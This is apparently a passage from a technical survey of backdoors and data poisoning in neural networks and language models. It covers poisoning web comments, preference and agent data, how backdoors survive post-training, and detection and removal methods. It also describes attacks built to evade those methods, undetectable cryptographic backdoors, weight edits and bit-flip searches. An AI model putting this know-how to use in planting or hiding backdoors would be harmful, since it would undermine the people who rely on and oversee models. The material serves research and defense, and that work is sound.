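Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated those odds for an attacker who posts comments on other people's web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled pages. When they inserted their own comments into stored copies of such pages, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text. Of those, 5.5% passed the filters behind Dolma 3, a newer version of the open corpus. Multiplying the three gives

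0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about one attempt in 750. Getting 250 documents into the corpus would then take roughly 190,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

That estimate, though, combines the figure of 250, which comes from long documents full of random tokens, with odds that come from readable comments averaging 37.5 words. Random tokens may pass the filters at a different rate, so the estimated number of attempts is rough. Graf and colleagues also tested having a model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of planted claims.

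Public filters do little to separate poisoned text from clean text of the same kind. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of tools that opponents of AI already run to trap web crawlers or spoil training data. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many open corpora, stored 564 distinct documents from three sites serving this output. One page from an earlier crawl had reached FineWeb, a published pretraining corpus. Two-thirds of the files in a hand-checked sample of one tool's code had errors, yet 93.6% of the tool's code passed a public filter, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of the tool's prose passed, depending on the filter, but the filters rejected it for its format rather than its errors. Data from three published backdoor attacks passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of the clean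 originals. The researchers had no access to companies' private filters and trained no models on the data, so the study doesn't show how well private filters work or whether the data damages models.

### Poisoned instructions and preferences

Post-training data is harder for an outsider to reach, because developers usually curate it privately. Souly and colleagues point out that some of it comes from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but few people have studied how practical that is. They also cite a 2023 study by Alexander Wan and colleagues in which just 100 poisoned instruction examples were enough to make a model treat chosen phrases as negative.

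*GREAT* (2025) summarizes earlier attacks that steered models by poisoning 1% to 5% of their preference data. Because these figures are shares, they don't show whether a fixed number of poisoned examples would be enough. A model can also learn the poisoned preference without consistently acting on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), after 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned, one model gave the attacker's preferred answer the higher probability in 98.7% of cases, up from 6.5%. The effect carried over only partly to the answers the model wrote for new prompts, possibly because preference training widens the gap in probability between two answers, which can happen while both remain unlikely. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data can also plant a backdoor during reinforcement learning in which software checks the answers and assigns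 the rewards.

### Harmful actions instead of gibberish

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to implant a harder and more dangerous behavior. Their backdoor was meant to make an agent, a model that operates a computer by issuing commands, issue a command the attacker chose. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then gave each model clean instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

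| Trigger | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text that the user's own request contains | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string that the attacker must place where the agent reads it | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

In these figures, a prompt counts as a success if the agent issues the command in at least one of 32 attempts. A 5% chance per attempt would give a success rate of 81%, so the figures aren't comparable with the attack success rates above. The measure does suit an attacker who gets many tries and needs only one to work. Without the trigger, the models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and their scores on ordinary tasks matched those of clean models.

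Poisoned documents that described the rule in ordinary prose produced the 92.7% result, while poisoned sample conversations that demonstrated it produced 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations in post-training overwrite an imitated pattern more easily than something the model has learned as a fact.

In their experiments, a share of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare-string backdoor still worked, but on only 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts each. Those 2,500 short documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues' 250 long ones. So a similar amount of text reliably made a raw model produce gibberish but rarely made a finished agent take a harmful action. The 2,500-document result comes from a single run, and it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the harder behavior and how much to post-training.

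Larger models were more vulnerable in this experiment, although all three sizes were trained on the same amounts of poisoned and clean text. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar result for fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights: a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion. But neither study tested models larger than Souly and colleagues' largest, which had 13 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues say they lacked the resources to test their trend at production scale.

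### What later training removes

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave early evidence in 2024 that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. Later results vary with the backdoor and the training.

Souly and colleagues tested only simplified versions of post-training. Further clean pretraining slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Fine-tuning on German questions with English answers worked much faster. It brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero in Pythia, and 100 examples cut it to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training deactivated a backdoor planted during instruction tuning.

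The same type of preference training barely affected the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the ordinary-text trigger, the attack success rate was 92.0% before preference training, 91.3% after it and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. This is plausibly in part because the preference data concerned harmless conversation, which has little to do with issuing commands. That can't be the whole explanation, because the backdoor also survived reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

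Planted opinions seem to fade more easily. Graf and colleagues added text to the pretraining data that favored one company over a rival, without using a trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, this raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the favored company by 19.0 percentage points, of which 2.6 remained after instruction tuning. A 65-million-parameter model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points. The larger model lost more of the effect, whereas in the agent experiment larger models ended up with stronger backdoors. The two experiments used different behaviors, poisons and post-training, so they don't settle how size affects persistence.

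An attacker who supplies a pretrained model can design a backdoor to survive later training. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied software-writing agents that developers build on such models, and found that backdoors can stay active through harmless fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A backdoor may be more likely to survive if it is strong at the start and its gradients are compatible with those of the harmless training. The team used both factors to make a backdoor more persistent before the model's release. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that harmless reinforcement learning can even strengthen a backdoor, which fits earlier evidence that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies patterns a model already has.

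## Finding and removing backdoors

Later training may leave a backdoor in place, so a defender who suspects one has to search for it or remove it deliberately. Each well-known method assumes that a backdoor leaves a particular kind of trace, and for each method someone has built a backdoor that does not leave that trace.

### Searching the training data

In its last hidden layer, a network represents each image as a list of numbers, often a few hundred of them. A poisoned image gets its label from the trigger, while a clean image of the same class gets it from ordinary features, so the two kinds tend to have different lists. Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Mądry built a defense on this in 2018, which they called spectral signatures. For each label, the defender takes the lists r(x) of all images with that label, subtracts their average r̄, and finds the direction v along which the results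 are most spread out. Each image then gets a score:

score(x) = ((r(x) − r̄) · v)²

If a class contains two groups with clearly different averages, v points roughly from one group to the other. The smaller group lies farther from the overall average and gets higher scores. The defender deletes the highest-scoring images, removing 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned images, and trains a new network on the rest. In most tests on CIFAR-10, this cut the attack success rate to a few percent or less.

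Bryant Chen and colleagues at IBM proposed activation clustering in the same year. It splits each class's lists of activations into two clusters. Because the algorithm returns two clusters even for a clean class, the method treats a cluster as poison only if it is unusually small. On handwritten digits, it distinguished poisoned images from clean ones with more than 99% accuracy.

Both methods fail if poisoned and clean images don't separate inside the network. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker who can only add data can cause this by also putting the trigger on some images that keep their correct labels. The trigger alone then doesn't determine the label, so the network has to combine it with the image's other features, and the two groups mix. This is an example of the limit that Khaddaj and colleagues described for methods that examine only the data.

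### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

Someone who downloads a model usually has no training data to search. Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, needs only the model and some clean images. It assumes that the trigger is small. Pushing arbitrary images into one class normally takes a large change, but in a backdoored network a small one is enough for the target class. For every class t, the method uses gradient descent on the pixels to find the mask m and pattern p that minimize

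[average of L(f(x̃), t) over clean images] + λ · [sum of the entries of m]

where x̃ = x ⊙ (1 − m) + p ⊙ m. The first term rewards a pattern that sends every image to class t, the second keeps the altered area small, and λ sets the balance between them. The result is one trigger size per class. An outlier test then compares each size with the median of all of them, using the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that median:

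anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes follow a bell curve. If the median size is 100 and the MAD is 10, a class that needs a trigger of only 20 has an index of 80 / 14.8, or about 5.4. The method flags unusually small triggers with an index above 2. In the original tests, every backdoored network scored above 3 and every clean one below 2.

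Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, note that Neural Cleanse works against patches but can miss blended and warped triggers. A trigger that covers the whole image doesn't fit into a small mask. Later methods try to find these triggers too. FeatureRE searches the network's internal features instead of the image's pixels, and UNICORN searches both.

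Choudhary and colleagues then built a backdoor that evades all three. They measured detection by the distinguishing advantage, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect detection. It averaged 0.12 across nine combinations of network and dataset. Their attack edits the weights directly, so it requires more access than poisoning does.

### Testing inputs as they arrive

STRIP, which Yansong Gao and colleagues proposed in 2019, leaves the model alone and checks each input. It blends the input with many different clean images and looks at how much the predictions vary. Blending a dog with a truck, a ship and a frog normally gives unstable answers. If the input carries a strong trigger, the model keeps giving the target label. STRIP measures the variation by entropy,

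H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i, and averages it over the blends. With ten classes, a completely undecided model has an entropy of 3.3 bits. A model that gives one class 99% has about 0.1. STRIP rejects inputs whose average entropy is too low. With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean inputs, it let through fewer than 1% of triggered ones on digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs.

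The method works only if the trigger remains effective after blending. Nguyen and Tran's warp does not, because overlaying a second image disturbs the distortion that the network has learned to recognize, so their triggered images had about the same entropy as clean ones. The method can also miss a backdoor that fires only on images from one class, since blending changes which class an image appears to belong to.

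### Pruning and retraining

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg found neurons in BadNets that were active only when the trigger was present. Fine-pruning, a 2018 method from Kang Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, removes such neurons without identifying the trigger. The defender runs clean images through the network, deletes the neurons that respond least, and then retrains the remaining network on clean data. In the best case, this reduced the attack success rate to 0% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

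The same paper describes how an attacker who expects pruning can place the backdoor in neurons that clean images also use and leave the inactive neurons as decoys. The method therefore includes retraining, which adjusts the neurons that clean images activate. Retraining alone would do little to a backdoor in neurons that clean images leave inactive, just as clean emails never changed the weight w₃ in the spam filter.

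Retraining on clean data lowered the attack success rate of Choudhary and colleagues' backdoor in some configurations, but not reliably in others. An attacker can, in principle, make such retraining useless. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives identical answers and that gradient descent never changes. The new network is redundant enough that changing any single weight doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero whatever loss the defender chooses. The proof covers only gradient steps, so it doesn't rule out removing the backdoor by pruning or by randomly changing many weights at once.

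### Scanners for language models

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started a program called TrojAI in 2020 to develop ways to detect backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches that came out of it. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the model. It was fast and did best on small models when the defender had comparable models for reference, but in large models the signs of a backdoor became too faint. Trigger inversion, which Neural Cleanse uses, needed much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the program's competitive rounds.

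Neither approach carried over easily from images to text. Clean models also complicated detection because they can learn shortcuts that behave like backdoors, such as linking cows with grass. A detector can correctly find such a "natural Trojan" but wrongly conclude that somebody planted it. Removal remained unsolved because the program's methods reduced the threat, but a defender could not be certain that the model was clean afterwards. For large language models, Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection obsolete, since there are too many possible texts to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

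Results from November 2026 are better than this verdict suggests, but each covers a narrow kind of backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scan that examines a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model and ranks every token in the vocabulary by how suspicious it looks. On two small open-weight models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. An attacker who knew which layers the scan examines and kept the backdoor's changes out of them reduced this to 0 of 16. The evasion did not weaken the attack, which still had a 100% success rate when those layers were filled with noise.

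In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed another model's weights. The hidden rule in these tests made the second model replace one web host with another. The first model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates (85%) and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). It flagged none of the 47 when the researchers removed the lines that showed the rule, but 41 when they removed the same number of other lines, so it was relying on evidence of the rule. However, it flagged only 1 of 47 when the instructions said the replacement was intended. An attacker who can supply a plausible explanation with the update could therefore avoid detection.

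A false-alarm rate of 2.2% is also high if backdoors are rare. If one update in 1,000 were backdoored, the reader would raise about 26 false alarms for every backdoor it found. The reader could still help choose which updates a person should examine.

Other tests provide less evidence about error rates. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested a scanner on only three backdoored and five clean models, and the scanner labeled clean models "suspicious". *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in missing tokens instead of writing from left to right. Its detector checks for an anomaly that the trigger causes in the model's first round of predictions, and the paper reports few false positives on clean models. Training the model to hide the anomaly also removed the backdoor. This is encouraging because most detectors fail when the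 attacker adapts.

### A backdoor locked by a digital signature

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues asked whether an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find. A test is efficient, in the usual cryptographic sense, if its running time grows at most like a fixed power of the key length n. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient tester who can only query the model can distinguish a backdoored model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage. It is white-box undetectable if this remains true when the tester can read every weight.

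The first construction is a simple backdoor that divides the input's numbers into n groups and counts the non-negative entries in each. It fires only if the counts match a secret pattern of odd and even. A given input fits a randomly chosen pattern with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so ordinary tests will practically never trigger the backdoor, but the attacker can make any input fit by changing at most n signs, one per group. However, the network has to contain the pattern, so anyone who finds it can use the backdoor too.

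A digital signature removes this weakness. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures, and the public key is of no practical help in forging one. The attacker treats the input as three parts: the main content w, one bit y for the desired answer, and a stretch σ that can hold a signature. If h is the honest model, with answers between −1 and 1, the backdoored model is

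h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

In a loan application, the signature could be stored in the least significant digits. The attacker changes at most n + 1 bits and gets the answer specified by y.

A tester could notice a difference between h̃ and h only by submitting an input with a valid signature, which would mean forging one. The proof covers any type of model whose inputs are long enough to hold a signature. It assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist, an assumption that most of cryptography also depends on. Seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

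The guarantee doesn't cover a tester who reads the weights, because the network contains the circuit that checks signatures. Such a tester might recognize the circuit and conclude that the model has a backdoor, but still couldn't produce an input that activates it.

### A backdoor hidden in the random draw

To fool a tester who sees everything, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues turned to a simpler kind of model. Random Fourier Features is a method that computes m random features of the input and trains only the weights that combine them:

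h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

An honest trainer draws the entries of each gᵢ from a bell curve and then never changes them. The attacker draws them from a distribution that looks the same but hides a secret vector k, for which

gᵢ · k ≈ ½, up to a whole number, for every i

Adding k to an input therefore moves the argument of every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(2π(z + ½)) = −cos(2πz), every feature changes sign, so a value of 0.81 becomes about −0.81. This flips the sign of the weighted sum and therefore the prediction, even though the formula contains no rule that checks for the trigger.

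Plotted as points, the tampered vectors lie in thin parallel layers, so cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Someone who knows the direction of k can see the layers, but from any other direction the points look like an ordinary round cloud. Distinguishing the layered points from a round cloud is a version of the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Any spectral test that caught this backdoor would therefore solve a problem on which much of the newest cryptography relies.

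The attacker trains the weights wᵢ honestly, on exactly the data that the client specified. Even a client who could verify every step of the training would miss the backdoor unless they also controlled the random draw. (Tampered randomness can harm ordinary training too, without such proofs.)

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the construction with two standard numerical libraries, which shows that it doesn't require special cryptographic software. Their statistical tests found no detectable difference between backdoored and clean models. The theory predicts this result, but the result is weak evidence for the theory, which covers all efficient tests, because they ran only a handful. They didn't try to reproduce the proof that ties detection to lattice problems.

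The backdoor itself has two weaknesses. Anyone who sees one input before and after the attacker alters it can subtract the two to recover k, which then works on every input. Also, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the 2022 paper never showed that the key gives its owner any power that others lack. Although the tampering is undetectable, an efficient attacker without the key can find altered inputs that work even better.

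### From one layer to deep networks

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. Its security depends on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), which here means detecting that random data vary slightly more along one unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates. Later papers extend the proofs to larger networks, but each extension has some restriction.

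| Construction | Models covered | What the tester may read | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, signatures | Any model with long enough inputs | Only answers to queries | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer of cosines with fixed random weights | Everything, including the training data | Lattice problems are hard |
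| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, random ReLU | One hidden layer of ReLU neurons with fixed random weights | Everything | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers | All weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer that compresses the input | Everything | None |

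*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends undetectable backdoors to language models, but the result holds only if the honest training process also ends by obfuscating the model, which means scrambling its program so that nobody can tell how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical.

The attack by Choudhary and colleagues comes closest to the models that people download. It changes a few columns of weights in the final layers and hides the change with random noise. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded more than 93% of the time. However, the proof compares the backdoored model to a clean model with the same kind of noise added, because nobody knows what distribution clean pretrained weights should follow. The researchers argue that a sound detector must not reject a model that behaves properly just because its weights are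 noisy. A buyer who has the original weights doesn't need to accept that comparison and can ask why the weights changed. Accuracy on clean inputs also fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a careful buyer would notice a drop at the upper end of that range.

Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor is undetectable without any unproven assumption, because the tampered weights have nearly the same distribution as honest ones. Even a tester with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage in telling them apart, roughly √(m/n) if the first layer compresses n numbers to m. The backdoor lets its owner make very different inputs look almost alike to the network, rather than flip the answer with a small change. Without the key, no efficient attacker should be able to find such pairs, but this does depend on lattice problems being hard.

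Both of the more specialized assumptions still stand. According to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026), decades of work have produced no efficient way to detect a hidden, fully connected group in a random network of n points if the group is much smaller than √n, and the hardness of sparse PCA follows from the hardness of that problem. In November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on two lattice-based encryption standards. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations and that a panel of cryptographers found no quantum improvement against less structured lattices. The random-feature backdoor relies on lattices without special structure.

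### Why poisoned labels can't hide a secret rule

All of these attackers control the model or its randomness. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who controls only the labels of training examples can't get the same protection. Suppose the trigger is a complicated rule with endless variants, so that blocking one variant is useless. The backdoor works only if the model learns this rule from the poisoned examples, and a defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same training process to learn it too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the model can't learn it either, and the backdoor fails.

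Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are consistent with this. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the rule depended on a key that was cryptographically hard to recover.

The theorem assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs that set off the backdoor and inputs that don't. Finding inputs that set it off is often the hardest part, and the proof doesn't help with that. It also doesn't establish whether the defender can then remove the backdoor.

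### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can also try to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether one exists. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the model's answers over slightly noisy copies of the input. This protects against triggers that are small compared with the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. The attacker can also corrupt the model's answers in the whole neighborhood of one chosen input, so that the model gives the wrong answer on every noisy copy.

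*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by querying the model at points far from the input. The approach is inspired by an old trick for repairing faulty programs. Suppose a program for addition modulo n gives wrong results on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, one can pick a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. Each run uses the program three times, so it fails at most 45% of the time. The majority answer over many runs is almost certainly right, even if the program is wrong about x + y itself.

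The same idea works for a model whose correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. To get a safe prediction for an input x*, the defender picks two random points on a straight line with x*, queries the model at both, and extrapolates linearly from its outputs to x*. Each point, taken alone, looks like a typical input, so a model that is accurate on average will usually be right at both. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the results. The method needs no labeled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input dimensions, but the errors can grow in proportion to it.

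They also give a version for polynomials, with larger errors, and one that cleans a whole model at once. The second works when a few simple patterns account for the correct answers, as in a shallow decision tree. The defender uses the suspect model only to find which patterns matter, then measures their weights again on fresh data, so the attacker's choices don't affect the new weights.

These guarantees assume only that the suspect model is accurate on average, which the defender can test, and make the strong assumption that the task is close to a linear function, a low-degree polynomial or a handful of simple patterns. Nobody has shown that this is true of recognizing faces or writing code, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

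### When a defender can recognize the trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask about an easier task than judging a model in isolation. The defender sees one particular input and has to decide whether it is a trigger. They formulate this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
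3. The attacker chooses a function f* that differs from f on x*, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The trigger is chosen at random in step 2 because, if the attacker could pick it, the honest and backdoored functions could swap roles and no defense would be possible.

With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the type of function, which is the largest number of inputs that functions of this type can label in every possible way. The defender's best probability of winning is about

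1 − (constant) · (VC dimension) · ε

and never less than one half. To achieve it, the defender takes a small sample of inputs with the suspect function's own labels and uses them to predict the label of the input in question. A small sample will probably miss all the altered inputs, so the prediction follows f. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer. The rarity that hides a backdoor from clean tests thus works in the defender's favor here.

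Deep networks have a very large VC dimension, and the general method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defense exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn that type of function from examples. They also prove that no efficient defense exists for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, assuming that one-way functions exist and that a strong form of obfuscation can make any two programs with the same behavior indistinguishable. Under these assumptions, an attacker can obfuscate the function so that even a defender with both the code and the trigger can't tell that the trigger is special.

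Defense can also be much easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches an answer. If inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, an answer that takes 20 questions to reach applies to about one input in a million. A backdoor that affects only rare inputs therefore has to sit deep in the tree, so the defender only needs to count the questions and reject the input if there are too many. This check takes no longer than running the tree once, and it works because the defender can see how the model arrives at its answer. No one has found a comparable shortcut for neural networks.

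## Which stored weights an attacker changes

An attacker who can edit a finished model can plant a backdoor without access to its training. They have to choose which of the model's millions or billions of weights to change, and by how much. An attacker who can replace the model file can adjust every weight slightly, while one who can only disturb the computer's memory can change only a few bits.

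### Moving every weight a little

Does a trained network have a backdoored version close by? Garg, Goel and Kumar (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, consider an attacker who downloads a public model, alters it, and then posts the altered copy or breaks into the server that hosts the original. If θ₀ stands for the original weights, the attacker looks for new weights θ that make this sum small:

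[sum of L(f_θ(T(x)), t) over triggered examples] + λ · [sum of L(f_θ(x), f_θ₀(x)) over clean examples]

subject to |θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every weight i

The objective resembles the one for data poisoning, but the clean term compares the new network with the original network's predictions instead of the true labels. The attacker wants to preserve the original's behavior, including its mistakes. The factor λ sets the balance between the two terms. To respect the limit ε, the program clips every weight after each step of gradient descent:

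θᵢ ← clamp(θᵢ, θ₀ᵢ − ε, θ₀ᵢ + ε)

A weight that started at 0.300 can end up anywhere between 0.295 and 0.305 if ε is 0.005.

Garg and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with 20-layer and 56-layer ResNets, a common family of image networks. The trigger was a dark patch, and the target label was "dog".

| Limit ε | Attack success, 20 layers | Clean accuracy (91.5% before) | Attack success, 56 layers | Clean accuracy (93.3% before) |
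|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 18.1% | 86.8% | 75.4% | 89.3% |
| 0.005 | 90.6% | 87.3% | 99.9% | 92.0% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 89.8% | above 99.9% | 92.2% |
| No limit | above 99.9% | 90.2% | above 99.9% | 92.9% |

These success rates include images that really show dogs, so an unaltered network would score about 10%. The deeper network was easier to backdoor under a tight limit, plausibly because it has more weights and small changes add up from layer to layer. Clean accuracy fell most under the tightest limit. Garg and colleagues suspect that when the weights can change only slightly, the search satisfies the backdoor term by doing worse on the clean one.

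The size of these changes depends on how it is measured. With ε at 0.005, no weight in the 56-layer network moved by more than 0.22% of the largest weight. But most weights are far smaller than the largest, and the changes added up to 7.5% of the total size of all weights. In one movie-review classifier with ε at 0.01, they added up to only 0.16%. The backdoor in that classifier worked 92.5% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 80.0% to 75.8%.

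Garg and colleagues point out that converting a model to a less precise number format also shifts its weights slightly, so a user could mistake the attacker's changes for the effects of conversion. This helps the attacker only if the user has no authentic checksum of the original file. Garg and colleagues also assume that the attacker has access to the original training data.

In their 2021 work on handcrafted backdoors, Sanghyun Hong and colleagues set chosen weights directly, without optimizing over training data, so that a chain of neurons responds to the trigger and pushes the output toward the target label.

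### Changing a few rows of a language model

A backdoor can also consist of larger changes to very few weights. The attacker in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* picks a trigger and a target text, then computes how the probability of that text depends on each weight. The program finds the row of a weight matrix with the steepest slope g and moves it:

row ← row − α · σ · g/‖g‖

Here σ is the standard deviation of the weights in that row, and α, usually 0.05, sets the step length. The program repeats this until the model outputs the target text.

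Altering Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 billion parameters, took 300 steps and about five and a half minutes. The target was a single short marker. The altered model differed from the original in roughly 5,600 parameters, or about 0.0002% of the total. On eight ordinary prompts, both versions ranked the same next token first at every position.

Phi-2 was the best case, though. In the main runs, eight of 18 models produced the exact target text, and a few more did so with larger steps or another trigger. The study compared ordinary behavior before and after the edit for six models, and only Phi-2 stayed within the study's limit for unintended change. The perplexity of Phi-4-mini on ordinary text rose from 33 to almost 10,900, which any user would notice. Longer targets that looked like a request to run a tool were harder too. They worked in three models but failed in Phi-2 even after 10,000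 steps. (Writing such a request is also not the same as carrying it out, because the software around the model can refuse it.)

A defender who has the original weights can easily find such an edit by comparing them with the edited ones. In Phi-2, the most altered row changed by 226 standard deviations more than the average row. None of the nine completed attempts to hide the edits, by capping the changes or spreading them over more rows, produced the target text. But the comparison also flagged harmless fine-tuning, so it can show that the weights were changed but not why.

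Rounding Phi-2's weights to 8-bit precision stopped the exact target text from appearing. Rounding can erase an attacker's small edits, although Garg and colleagues had expected it to help the attacker by hiding them. An attacker who knows how the victim will round the weights might be able to plan the edits accordingly.

When the original model is unavailable, the study's scanner inserts rare tokens into chat prompts and checks whether the model's output looks like a harmful action. In a later round with 22 models, it identified four of the five backdoored ones. It labeled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", so that label carries almost no information. The scanner's rules came from work on these same models, so four out of five may overstate how well it detects backdoors in other models.

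### What one flipped bit does

Attackers who reach the weights through memory, for instance by Rowhammer, can only flip stored bits, so they can't set a weight to any value they like. The effect of a flip depends on the weight's number format.

In the 8-bit example from earlier, flipping the top bit turned the integer 3 into −125. The same flip moves any integer in the layer by 128 steps, which is the largest change a single flip can make. With a step size of 0.005, the weight changes by 0.64, about the size of the largest weight in the layer.

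Floating-point numbers allow much larger jumps. The standard 16-bit format has one sign bit, five exponent bits that encode a number e, and ten fraction bits that encode a number m:

value = (−1)^sign · 2^(e − 15) · (1 + m/1024)

For 0.5, m is 0 and e is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the first exponent bit gives 11110, which is 30, and the value becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. The flip adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 65,536. Many language models use BF16, another 16-bit format with eight exponent bits, in which the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

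Flipping the top exponent bit of a 32-bit floating-point weight can make the weight so large that it dominates everything the later layers compute. Rakin and colleagues found that one such flip in a randomly chosen weight made an image network malfunction. Attackers hardly need a search algorithm to do this, so most research on image networks has concentrated on 8-bit weights.

### Progressive bit search

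In an 8-bit network, most flips do very little. Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in ResNet-18 and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet. The network has 93 million weight bits, so trying all combinations is out of the question. Their progressive bit search builds up a set of harmful flips one at a time:

1. Run a small batch of images through the network and compute the slope of the loss for every bit. The network's own original answers serve as labels, so the attacker needs no correct ones.
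2. In each layer, take the bit with the steepest slope. If flipping it should raise the loss, flip it, measure the loss, and flip it back.
3. Compare the measured losses and keep the flip from the layer where the loss was highest.
4. Start again with the altered network, until its accuracy is no better than guessing.

The slopes for the bits follow from the binary code. For a weight w with step size s, they are

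∂L/∂b₇ = −128 · s · ∂L/∂w

∂L/∂bₖ = 2ᵏ · s · ∂L/∂w, for the other bits, k = 0 to 6

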